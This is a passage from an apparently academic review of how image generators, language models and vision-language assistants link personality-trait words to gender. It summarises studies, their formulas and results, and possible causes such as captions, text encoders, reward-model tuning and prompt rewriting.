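The best recent evidence about default gender representation comes from Balestri, who tested the versions of two commercial systems available in late January 2026. Across four neutral prompts, women made up 93.7% of the images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 29.4% of those from GPT Image 1.5. Because these defaults differ so much, testing the two systems with trait prompts would require adjectives from both ends of each trait dimension.

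The table lists the tests that used trait adjectives.

| Study | Design | Systems | Date | Result for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 32 adjectives from opposed pairs, 12 pictures each | DALL-E 2, Midjourney 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pictures from October 2022 | Agency and communion effects in Midjourney, communion only in Stable Diffusion, neither in DALL-E 2 |
| Naik and Nushi | 63 adjectives, 50 pictures each | DALL-E 2 | Published 2023 | Only men for 14 adjectives; at least as many women as men for five, all about warmth |
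| Luccioni and colleagues, first version | 20 adjectives combined with 150 occupations | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, DALL-E 2 | 2023 | Published version counts genders for occupations only |
| Messingschlager and Appel | Competence and warmth adjectives with "scientist" | Midjourney | Pictures from 2023 | More men for competence words than for warmth words |
| Weinmann and colleagues | "Person", "warm person" and "competent person", 64 pictures each per platform | DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Midjourney 6.1 | Pictures from March and April 2025 | Fewer women for "competent" on all three; no significant change for "warm" |
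| Friedrich and colleagues | 20 adjectives in nine languages, 100 pictures per prompt | MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4, Lumina 2 | Final version 2025 | Clear skew, but weaker than for occupations; scores do not give its direction |

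## Experiments with language models and image-reading assistants

In 2025 tests, most language models wrote more female characters when prompted with feminine trait words than with masculine ones, though occupations had a stronger effect. Other tests state the gender in the prompt and measure how agentic or communal the text is. In these tests, models often wrote nearly the same documents about women and men but different messages to them. Assistants that answer questions about photos mostly linked favourable traits to women and unfavourable ones to men, whether or not this matched gender stereotypes.

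### Filling in blanks

Early tests used masked language models, which predict a missing word in a sentence. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, applied the ABC model's 16 pairs of opposed traits to two of them, BERT and RoBERTa. One of their measures shows how much naming a group raises the probability of a trait:

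score = log [P(trait | "[group] are ___") / P(trait | "___ are ___")]

The division is needed because a common word like "poor" is fairly likely for any group. The researchers also devised a sensitivity test, which measures how much a model's final layer would have to change for the trait to become its top prediction.

They compared the scores with ratings by 133 Americans, who judged how society views 25 groups. According to *SODAPOP* (2022), the raters placed women at 46.8 and men at 81.4 on a scale from powerless (0) to powerful (100).

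The models matched the human ratings only loosely. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, and the best result was 0.199, for RoBERTa with the sensitivity test. This means that the model and the raters put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. That score covers all 25 groups, so it doesn't show how well RoBERTa reproduced gender stereotypes in particular. The test also goes from groups to traits, as a psychologist's checklist does.

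*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compared seven masked language models with the results of personality questionnaires, on which women score higher than men for agreeableness and neuroticism. It found only a small gender bias in the models, whereas psychologists had found a medium-sized difference between women and men.

### Characters built from a trait

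Newer models can write whole stories, which makes the test more like prompting an image generator with a trait. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for simple children's stories, either with no other requirement or with a trait that the story had to include. They classified 12 traits as stereotypically male, such as assertiveness, and 12 as stereotypically female, such as empathy. A program counted the male and female words in each story, including names.

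The table shows their results converted to the female share of all gendered words, rounded to whole percentages. The R1 models are smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, labeled by size in billions of parameters.

| Model | No trait | Female-typed trait | Male-typed trait | Difference between trait types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 39% | 24% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 33% | 24% | 9 points |
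| R1, 70 billion | 31% | 42% | 24% | 18 points |
| R1, 32 billion | 29% | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| R1, 7 billion | 53% | 51% | 50% | 2 points |

In the four larger models, female-typed traits raised the female share and male-typed traits lowered it. The last column is the most reliable result because it does not depend on the default. The shifts from the default are less certain because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall averages for stories with one trait. For example, the smallest model's overall average skews clearly male, even though its stories were nearly balanced with both kinds of trait.

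The word count covers the whole story, so it doesn't show which character has the trait. A story about a caring boy and his mother would count as partly female because of the mother. Masoudian and colleagues chose this measure to capture the story's overall gender balance, but it probably makes the link between a trait and the character's gender look weaker than it is.

Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, a set of 14 gender-bias tests for language models, looked at the character instead. One of the tests, GenderBench's *Inventories*, uses 149 descriptions from three psychological word lists, including Bem's inventory and the list by Gaucher and colleagues. The prompt says that the user is writing a novel and needs a profile for a character who "is affectionate" or "is aggressive". A program counts the pronouns in the answer to find the character's gender. The score is:

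stereotype rate = share of men for masculine words − share of men for feminine words

A score of 0 means that the type of word made no difference, and 1 means that every masculine word produced a man and every feminine word a woman. In March 2025, the scores of 12 models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.32 for Microsoft's Phi-4. GPT-4o scored 0.28, meaning that it produced men about 28 percentage points more often for masculine words than for feminine ones. The same test with occupations gave higher scores, from 0.57 to 0.84.

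The two studies differ on the default gender. GPT-4o used mostly male words in the children's stories, but Pikuliak found that the models wrote disproportionately many female characters and gave men mainly stereotypically male traits or jobs. The different tasks could explain this, since a short children's tale and a backstory for a novel may draw on different kinds of fiction. In both studies, GPT-4o's gender balance shifted in the stereotypical direction with the trait, which is another reason to report the contrast between traits as well as the share of women.

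*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that people strongly associate supposedly neutral physical descriptions with one gender, and that 16 language models only partly reproduced those associations. A test of personality traits should therefore avoid prompts that also mention a person's build or hair.

### Asking an assistant about a photo

A vision-language assistant takes a picture and a question and answers in text. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open-weight assistants on 5,000 photos of adults, balanced between women and men. The researchers asked whether the person in each photo had a certain trait and offered "yes", "no" and "unsure" as answers. They used ten favourable and ten unfavourable adjectives and varied the wording of the question so that the result would not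 depend on one phrasing.

For each trait, they compared the average probability of "yes":

difference = average P(yes | photo of a man) − average P(yes | photo of a woman)

In every model, more than 65% of the traits showed a significant gender difference, and in two models 95% did. The models assigned "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" higher probabilities for men, and tended to assign favourable traits higher probabilities for women. Exceptions included "humble", which had a higher probability for men. The models also attributed most of the 21 work skills in the study to women.

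The models' association of "arrogant" with men fits the usual stereotypes, since the word describes a lack of communion. Their association of "moody" with men is more informative because survey respondents strongly associate emotionality with women. The word's negative valence seems to have influenced the models more than its meaning did.

The researchers checked this with a second set of adjectives, chosen because people associate them with one gender, such as "brutal" with men and "hysterical" with women. "Hysterical" can separate the two explanations, because the stereotype predicts more "yes" answers for women, while a general tendency to judge men less favourably predicts more for men. For "brutal", both predict more "yes" answers for men. The researchers report that the models again associated negative traits with men and positive ones with women. Valence can therefore override a gender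 stereotype, at least in these systems.

The photos may also explain the difference. The researchers removed pictures that revealed an occupation, but they did not match the women and men on facial expression. If the women smiled more often, a model could rate them as less moody and less irritable because of their smiles rather than their gender. Repeating the test with photos matched for expression would show how much of the difference remains.

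The models could have avoided the problem by answering "unsure", the sensible reply when a photo can't show whether someone is arrogant, but they did so for only 9% to 31% of the prompts, depending on the model family. Fine-tuning reduced the gender differences with the least loss of general ability, but the researchers trained the models to make "yes" and "no" equally likely rather than to answer "unsure".

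### Measuring agency in texts about women and men

The photo test gives the model a person's gender and asks about traits. Studies of model-written text do this less directly, by stating a person's gender and measuring how agentic or communal the text is.

Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang built a classifier for this purpose as part of their Language Agency Bias Evaluation. It is a version of BERT that they trained on sentences from biographies. It labels a sentence agentic if it describes independent, goal-directed behaviour or achievement, and communal if it describes warmth, cooperation or relationships. "She founded the debating club" would be agentic, and "She comforted new students" communal. Two simple formulas turn these labels into a measure of bias:

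agency score of a text = agentic sentences / all sentences

agency gap = average score for texts about men − average score for texts about women

The classifier labelled 91.69% of its test sentences correctly. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, a measured gap is only about 83% of the true one, so a gap of 0.25 would suggest a true gap of about 0.30. A more serious weakness is that the classifier must label every sentence either agentic or communal, even though "She led the team with great kindness" is both and "She studied biology" is arguably neither. The score also falls when a text gains communal sentences, even if it has as many agentic ones as before. It therefore measures the balance between agency and communion, although psychologists treat them as separate dimensions.

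Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, used this classifier to test whether a biased writing assistant affects what people write. They prepared four short biographies of undergraduates, each in a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. The assistant was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave one version of the assistant hidden instructions to judge each student by experience and skills alone, and the other hidden instructions to steer men and women toward stereotypical occupations.

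The model first wrote career plans on its own. Then 123 university students each wrote one career plan, either without AI or with one of the two assistants.

| Writer | Agency gap | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, neutral instructions | 0.019 | No |
| Llama 3.3, biased instructions | 0.343 | Yes |
| Students without AI | 0.117 | Yes, narrowly |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 0.032 | No |
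| Students with the biased assistant | 0.242 | Yes |

The biased instructions barely changed the agency score for the model's writing about men, which went from 0.610 to 0.631, but lowered the score for women from 0.591 to 0.288. The occupations may explain much of this fall, because a plan to become a nurse will contain more sentences about caring for others than a plan to become an engineer.

Hossain and colleagues report a significantly larger gap with the biased assistant than with the neutral assistant or without AI. In a rough calculation from their published figures, the first difference is about three times its standard error, but the second is less than twice its standard error and therefore much less secure. They also suggest that the neutral assistant may have reduced the students' own stereotyping, but with about 20 essays per group, the fall from 0.117 to 0.032 could easily be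 due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's bias can reach its users' writing. The researchers created the bias with their instructions, and Llama 3.3 showed almost none without them, so the experiment isn't evidence that the model is biased by default.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had models write German résumés for women and men and counted the agentic and communal words. The counts did not differ noticeably by gender. In 2023, however, Wan and colleagues found that recommendation letters written by models described men in more agentic terms and women in more communal terms. The newer models may be less biased, but letters also leave more room to praise someone's character than résumés, which mostly list facts.

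Some studies specify both a gender and a personality. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short workplace texts from the perspective of characters such as a ruthless male carpenter or a humble female nurse. They measured whether the sentences were closer in meaning to a list of stereotypically male words or a list of stereotypically female ones. Texts for characters with "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) were more stereotypical than those for characters with socially desirable traits, and personality often affected the score more than the stated gender.

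This measure can count a personality trait as a gender stereotype. A text about a scheming, domineering person will contain words like "dominate", which is on the male list, even if the character is a woman. Kumar and colleagues partly address this by having three raters compare pairs of texts. The raters found the text with a specified personality more stereotypical than the neutral version in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones. These results support a link between personality and perceived stereotyping, but they cover only 100 pairs.

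### Writing to women and men

A model can also adjust its style to the reader's gender. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for pairs of persuasive messages, such as one asking "my female coworker" and one asking "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They used 150 such requests, and another 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience.

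GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, including agentic and communal language, on a scale from −3 to 3. Because a model may favour whichever text comes first, the researchers had it score every pair in both orders and averaged the results. All 13 models wrote more communal, affectionate and polite messages to women and more agentic, direct and instrumental ones to men. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 differentiated significantly more between women and men than GPT-4.1 did.

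A judge that can tell the recipient's gender might rate a message as warmer because it addresses a sister. Pauli and colleagues checked the judge's reliability in several ways, including alternative ways of scoring the texts. Every message had a male or female recipient, so the results don't show whether models make messages to women warmer than usual or messages to men more forceful. The reliability checks can't settle this, but adding requests that identify the recipient only as "my coworker" would.

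Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, studied political advertising with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1. The models wrote messages for or against fossil fuels for people of a given gender and age group. One of the measures adds up three signs of forceful wording:

index = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*) + (*C* − *U*) / (*C* + *U*) + 0.1 × *I*

*H* and *L* count verbs that express high and low agency, *C* counts words of certainty such as "must", *U* counts hedges such as "might", and *I* counts commands. A message with six high-agency verbs, two low-agency ones, three words of certainty, one hedge and two commands would score 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2.

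Messages for men scored higher and were more assertive than messages for women, which put more emphasis on warmth and care. The gap grew when the prompt also gave a region and a theme such as patriotism. Islam calls the formula a persuasion index, but it measures only wording, and nobody tested whether messages with higher scores persuaded more people.

The prompts in this study are explicit requests for a message that suits women or men, so a model has to take gender into account to follow them. The stereotype lies in how it does so, by making the text for women warmer rather than, say, choosing different facts. Pauli and colleagues' lunch-shift message is harder to defend because the coworker's gender is irrelevant to the favour.

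The differences can be consistent without being large. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examined children's stories generated from prompts that varied the narrator and the country. The gender gap in agency language ranged from about 6% when the narrator was an aunt to 11% when it was an uncle, and the gap in communion language ran in the opposite direction. Both gaps kept the same direction for all 12 narrators and, averaged over models, for all 35 countries, although individual models reversed them in some countries. The gap had a consistent direction for language about sociability but not for language about morality, which is another sign that these two facets of communion should be treated separately.

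### Job advertisements

Job advertisements that ask for a "competitive" or "supportive" person contain trait adjectives, so researchers can give a model the text and have it choose a gender, or do the reverse. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took the first approach in *Who Gets the Callback?*. They gave six models 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview.

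The overall share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41.0%. It was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy or motivating others, and the man when it mentioned aggression or supervision. These associations come from real advertisements, where "empathy" often appears with a particular kind of job, so they don't show the effect of the word alone.

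Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the opposite direction by specifying the candidate's gender. They wrote 40 job advertisements with either agentic words like "decisive" or communal ones like "collaborative", following the list by Gaucher and colleagues. Six small models, with three to eight billion parameters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to candidates whose profiles differed only in gender.

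Women received lower scores for the agentic advertisements than for the communal ones, with an effect size (rank-biserial correlation) of 0.309. This means that if one picked a woman's score at random from each kind of advertisement, the communal score would be higher about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

The job titles changed along with the adjectives. Agentic advertisements were for jobs like "Regional Director" and communal ones for jobs like "Patient Care Coordinator". Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied both because titles and wording go together in real advertisements, and they also ran a version that varied only the description. The main result still combines the effect of adjectives like "decisive" with the effect of titles like "director". In Pikuliak's tests, occupations affected language models much more strongly than traits did, so the titles could easily account for a large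 part of the effect.

### Do the two directions agree?

Pikuliak tested the same 12 models in both directions, from trait to gender and from gender to description. The models tended to link traits to a gender, but they described women and men in mostly similar words. In GenderBench's *BusinessVocabulary*, the models wrote reference letters, motivational letters and performance reviews for people with male or female names. A program then counted the masculine and feminine words in these texts, using the three psychological word lists from the character test and some others.

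The table shows five of the models. The second column comes from a test of whether a model picks men, women or neither as more likely to make a stereotypical statement, such as "I am emotional".

| Model | Who would say this? | Character from a trait | Wording of business documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
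| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

No model's business documents scored above 0.02, although most of the models chose the gender of fictional characters partly by trait. However, the two kinds of score are not on the same scale. A character is either a man or a woman, so a strong association can produce a high score. Reference letters would score 1 only if they used only masculine words for men and only feminine words for women, which no sensible writer would do. Pikuliak also notes that most of the word lists are short and incomplete, so the count may miss differences that a reader would notice.

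The first two columns of scores both concern guesses of gender, but they rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score of all 12 models when it was asked who would make a statement, and the lowest when it invented a character. A low score on one trait test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't associate traits with gender.

Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eight models with German prompts in both directions. One set of prompts names a woman or a man and asks for a description. Another contains 457 descriptions that don't specify a gender, including personality traits, hobbies and occupations, and a third has six neutral prompts that establish the default. They report that all eight models reproduced gender stereotypes in open-ended writing, and that seemingly neutral nouns also influenced the gender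 the models assigned.

Five of the studies used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so more tasks can be compared. The table omits Kumar and colleagues' workplace texts because most of these texts specify a personality as well as a gender.

| Task for Llama 3.3 | How gender enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character from a trait (Pikuliak) | The model chooses it | Stereotype score of 0.27 |
| Business documents (Pikuliak) | Name and pronouns | Score of 0.02 |
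| Career plans, neutral instructions (Hossain and colleagues) | Name and pronouns | Agency gap of 0.019, not significant |
| Persuasive messages (Pauli and colleagues) | "Male" or "female" recipient | More agentic to men, more communal to women |
| Climate messages (Islam) | Male or female audience | More assertive to men, warmer to women |

The model wrote differently to women than to men, but wrote about them in almost the same way. It may adapt more to its readers than to the people it describes. But the last two tasks also state the gender explicitly, while the second and third only imply it through names and pronouns. A word like "female" could prompt the model to make gender relevant in any kind of text.

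Refusals also depend on the task. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many requests for political arguments aimed at women or men that Pauli and colleagues left these models out of that test. All three answered every request for a personal message, and their messages differed by gender. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's test, Llama 3.1 declined to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X for 6% of the advertisements, and the other models declined for 1.5% or fewer. Testers should report refusals separately, because counting only the answers would hide them.

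A closer comparison of the two directions, from trait to gender and from gender to trait, would use the same adjectives and the same kind of text for both. A tester could ask for stories about "a considerate colleague" and count the women, then ask for stories about "a female colleague" and "a male colleague" and count how often each is described as considerate. The tester could also ask for stories about just "a colleague" to measure the default share of women and see which gender's description departs from the usual one.

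## Where the skew comes from and whether it predicts bias elsewhere

A generator that draws mostly men for "a competent person" may have picked up the association from the captions in its training data, from the program that turns prompts into numbers, or from later tuning toward pictures that people like. The company that runs the generator may also change the prompt before the generator receives it. Researchers have some evidence for each of these causes, mostly from studies of occupations. They know much less about whether a generator's results on trait prompts predict how it portrays women and men in ordinary use.

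### What captions mention and what they leave out

Caption writers tend to mention only what seems noteworthy. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this habit in LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

This habit can make a model seem to exaggerate its training data when it mostly copies them. Seshadri and colleagues defined amplification as follows, with both shares in per cent:

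amplification = |share of women in generated pictures − 50| − |share of women in training pictures − 50|

For "engineer", women made up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" contain no gender words. In the training data, 40% of the engineers were women when the caption had gender words, and only 10% when it had none. The amplification disappears when the generated pictures are compared only with training pictures whose captions had no gender words.

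The researchers made the same comparison for 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 pictures for each combination. The table shows the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
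| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model nearly always follows it. For captions without gender words, the figure is 2.05 points, which is still small. The averages also exclude occupations whose majority gender differed between the training pictures and the output.

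A prompt for an engineer still produces a woman only one time in ten, although women appeared in a quarter of the model's training pictures of engineers. The study attributes much of this gap to how people write captions rather than to the model. Its findings don't show whether the output matches the workforce, since a model can match its captions and still show fewer women than actually work in a job.

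The mismatch could be worse for trait prompts. Someone captioning a photo of a confident woman will probably write "confident woman" rather than "confident person". A tester who compares the output for "a confident person" with every caption containing "confident" could therefore report amplification that comes mainly from the difference in wording.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons easier by labelling the perceived gender of people in about 108 million pictures. For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the gender balance in the training pictures with the gender associations of models trained on the same or similar data. A straight-line fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between categories in CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. These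 percentages describe variation between categories, so they don't show how much of the skew for any one word is due to captions. The fit was worse for a second list with more adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people.

They also tested 42 personality traits. Most appeared in a larger proportion of men's captions than of women's, and CLIP associated most of them with men. But the two measures were only weakly correlated across traits.

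Fraser and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced more pictures of women for the bare prompt but more pictures of men for trait words overall. If people use trait words more often in captions of men, almost any such word could push the output toward men, which could explain this result. The captions are much less useful for explaining why one trait produces more men than another.

### What the text encoder adds

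Before a generator draws anything, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, that encoder came from CLIP. If the encoder's numbers for "a competent person" are close to those for "a competent man", the generator starts out biased toward drawing men.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested CLIP on its own with words from the stereotype content model and the ABC model. They used 18,000 synthetic faces that differed in gender, race, age, smile, lighting or pose but stayed as similar as possible in other respects. For each face, they calculated how much closer it was to a trait prompt than to a neutral one:

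difference = similarity(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − similarity(face, "a photo of a person")

Men's faces were clearly closer than women's to favourable agency words and to unfavourable communion words. Competence words separated men's and women's faces less clearly. Frowning Black women had the lowest similarity to competence words of any group, and broadly smiling Black women had the highest.

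For low communion, the findings about captions, CLIP and image generators are consistent. Girrbach and colleagues found that men appeared with crime words 57% more often than their share of LAION-400M would predict. CLIP associates unfavourable communion words with men, and Fraser and colleagues found that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion both generated more men for such words. These results suggest that the skew passes from captions to generated pictures, but they don't prove it because they come from different words and models.

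The word "competent" greatly reduced the share of women in images from the generators that Weinmann and colleagues tested, but CLIP's competence scores show no clear gender division that would explain the drop. Hausladen and colleagues tested only one version of CLIP, though, and another encoder might give a different result.

Their test also uses both CLIP's text encoder and its image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Comparing text with text is closer to how Stable Diffusion uses CLIP. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, found that the encoder placed "nurse" nearer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". *FAIRT2V* (2026) measured a similar lean for 16 occupations and found that it tracked the gender of the people in generated videos. Researchers could easily make the same comparison with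 "competent person", "competent woman" and "competent man".

Researchers disagree about how much of the skew comes from the encoder. *FAIRT2V* calls text processing the primary source in video models. *LightFair* (2025) concludes that the encoder introduces the bias and the denoising network amplifies it. Mansi and colleagues argue that both parts carry the bias and have to be corrected together. When earlier methods corrected only the encoder, the generator often produced pictures with no recognisable nurse, because the rest of the network had learned to work with the encoder's original output. Correcting only the rest of the network left some of the gender skew. If the two parts depend on each other this closely, it may not be possible to say what percentage of a skew each one causes.

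### Tuning for pictures that people prefer

After the main training, developers often tune an image generator with a reward model, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, suspected that these programs reward good looks. They asked 47 people to rank faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality.

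Reward models learn from rankings like these. When the researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five reward models. They then tuned two generators with reward models, and the generated faces became more attractive, younger and noticeably more female.

This kind of tuning might help explain why Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney generated so many women in Weinmann and colleagues' test when the prompt had no trait adjective, although nobody has checked. It doesn't explain why adding "competent" lowered the share of women, unless the tuning also favours men for that word.

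Other experiments found the opposite skew, toward men. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of people in various occupations from prompts that didn't specify gender, then adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward. More than 39% of the women turned into men when ImageReward supplied the reward, and more than 26% did when CLIP supplied it. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found that training on one set of human preferences gave the reward model HPSv2.0 a strong preference for men.

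The prompts may account for part of the disagreement. Mannering and colleagues generated faces, while the other two studies mostly showed people at work or doing something, where ideas about which gender does what can outweigh attractiveness. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models tended to score men and women higher for jobs held mostly by their own gender. They also scored pictures against words from the stereotype content model and the ABC model, but on average about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences named an occupation. Tuning is therefore more likely to explain a generator's default share of men and women, or its pictures of engineers, than the effect of a trait adjective.

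### Hidden changes to the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show more diverse people when a prompt did not specify race or gender. Users soon found that if they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, the sign sometimes read "female" or "black", which suggests the service was adding such words to their prompts. With DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote prompts into longer descriptions, and OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompt with the image.

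Suppose a service rewrites a fraction *r* of its prompts and specifies a woman in half of those, whatever the adjective. If *p* is the share of women that the generator would produce without rewriting, then:

observed share = (1 − *r*) × *p* + *r* × ½

If *r* were one half, true shares of 70% for "person" and 20% for "competent person" would appear as 60% and 35%. The shift would shrink from 50 points to 25, even though the generator had not changed.

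A language model that rewrites prompts might not choose gender so evenly. In Pikuliak's test, GPT-4o partly followed stereotypes about traits when it chose the gender of fictional characters. If such a model turned "a competent person" into "a man in a tailored suit", the rewriting would create the association between competence and men, and the tester would wrongly attribute it to the image generator.

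Prompt rewriting can't explain every skew. Friedrich and colleagues found that adjective prompts gave unequal numbers of women and men in AltDiffusion, CogView4 and Lumina 2, which have public weights and so can be run without a company's hidden changes to the prompt.

### Why a count cannot separate the causes

In Weinmann and colleagues' study, adding "competent" to the prompt lowered the share of women least for DALL·E 3, from 48% to 28%. One explanation is that DALL·E 3 associates the word with men less strongly than the other generators do. Another is that Microsoft's version, which the study used, specified a gender in half of its prompts, split equally between women and men. By the formula above, the generator itself would then have produced 46% women for "person" and 6% for "competent person", a fall of 40 points, almost the same as Midjourney's 42. Both explanations predict the same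 counts, so generating more pictures would not help to choose between them.

Choosing between them requires an experiment that changes or examines one stage of the process at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Find training captions that contain the adjective and resemble the prompt, then count the women and men in their pictures | A lower share of women than for similar captions without the adjective |
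| Text encoder | Compare the numbers for "a competent person" with those for "a competent woman" and "a competent man" | A stronger lean toward the man than for "a person" |
| Tuning | Use the same prompts and seeds before and after tuning | A shift that appears or grows after tuning |
| Rewriting | Send the same prompts with and without rewriting, and read the rewritten text | Different shares, or gender words that depend on the adjective |

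Outsiders can run the first three experiments only if the developer has published the training captions, the encoder and an untuned version of the model. Older open models are therefore the easiest to explain, but most people use commercial products, whose developers could run all four experiments themselves.

The causes can also act together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. For example, the encoder can learn an association from captions, tuning can then strengthen it, and rewriting can partly hide it.

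### From trait prompts to everyday requests

If trait prompts reveal something general about a model, their results should resemble the model's pictures of ordinary life. The best evidence on such pictures comes from *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, and had about 2.3 million pictures after removing those without a clear gender. None of the prompts consisted of a trait adjective and "person".

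| Kind of prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care (88% women), crafting (85%), volunteering (82%) | Car maintenance (8%), mowing (3%), football (2%) |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear (83%), jewellery (77%) | Vehicles (26%), metal objects (21%) |
| Occupations | Nursing (96%), social work (90%) | Construction (1%), installation work (0%) |

Baby care, volunteering and nursing fit the association between women and communion. But crafting has little to do with getting along with others, and mowing a lawn is not especially agentic. Eagly's social role theory fits the table better than the Big Two do, because many of the differences follow the traditional division of labour. A generator could show no gender shift for "kind" or "decisive" and still draw men in nearly all its images of people mowing lawns.

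Nobody has yet run both kinds of prompt on the same image generators to see whether the scores agree. Five models would be too few, because a rank correlation as high as 0.9 between the two tests could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). There is some reason to doubt that the scores would agree, since even two tests that both asked the model to guess a gender ranked Pikuliak's 12 language models differently.

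Trait prompts also differ from the prompts people usually write. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, studied DiffusionDB, which contains 1.8 million different prompts that users of the chat platform Discord wrote for Stable Diffusion. The median prompt in their analysis had 23 words, while "a photo of the face of a sensitive person" has nine. The words that best distinguished prompts for women from prompts for men mostly described looks, such as "beautiful" and "sexy" for women and "bearded" and "handsome" for men. Others were names of artists and actors.

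The analysis can't show how often users leave gender open, because Asadchy and Schich selected prompts that contained words such as "woman" or "guy". They also searched for words that separate the two groups, so they would miss a trait adjective that users apply equally to both. The users were early adopters on one platform, and many wanted fantasy art. People who ask a chatbot for a picture to go with a presentation may well write shorter, plainer requests. Still, "portrait of a friendly person" is clearly not typical of the prompts in this collection, and in a longer prompt the clothes, setting or art style could easily outweigh the adjective.

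Defenders of trait prompts can reply that artificial prompts make it easier to isolate the cause of a skew. A real prompt with 23 words contains many possible causes, while "a person" and "a competent person" differ by only one word. Hausladen and colleagues make a similar argument for controlled pictures. Their synthetic faces showed clear differences between groups, which became blurred in two collections of ordinary photographs where smiles, lighting and pose also varied. A tester who started with realistic material might have missed these differences.

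This is a good defence of the claim that a word changes a model's output, but it doesn't show that the word has the same effect in other prompts. Researchers could get both control and realism by taking real prompts that leave gender open, adding "competent" to each, and comparing the pictures before and after. This would show whether the word still has an effect among 20 others.

### Whether the score is a sound measurement

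In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply social science standards to measurements of algorithms and measurements made by them. They ask, among other things, whether a measure gives similar results when repeated, agrees with other measures of the same thing, and predicts what it should.

Trait prompts give uneven results when tests are repeated. Balestri found that the share of women for a bare prompt can change drastically with the wording. By contrast, when Girrbach and colleagues replaced "a person" with "someone", "an individual", "a friend" and "a colleague" in their study of everyday prompts, the shares changed only slightly on average. Their prompts also named an activity, place, object or job, so the choice of noun probably mattered less.

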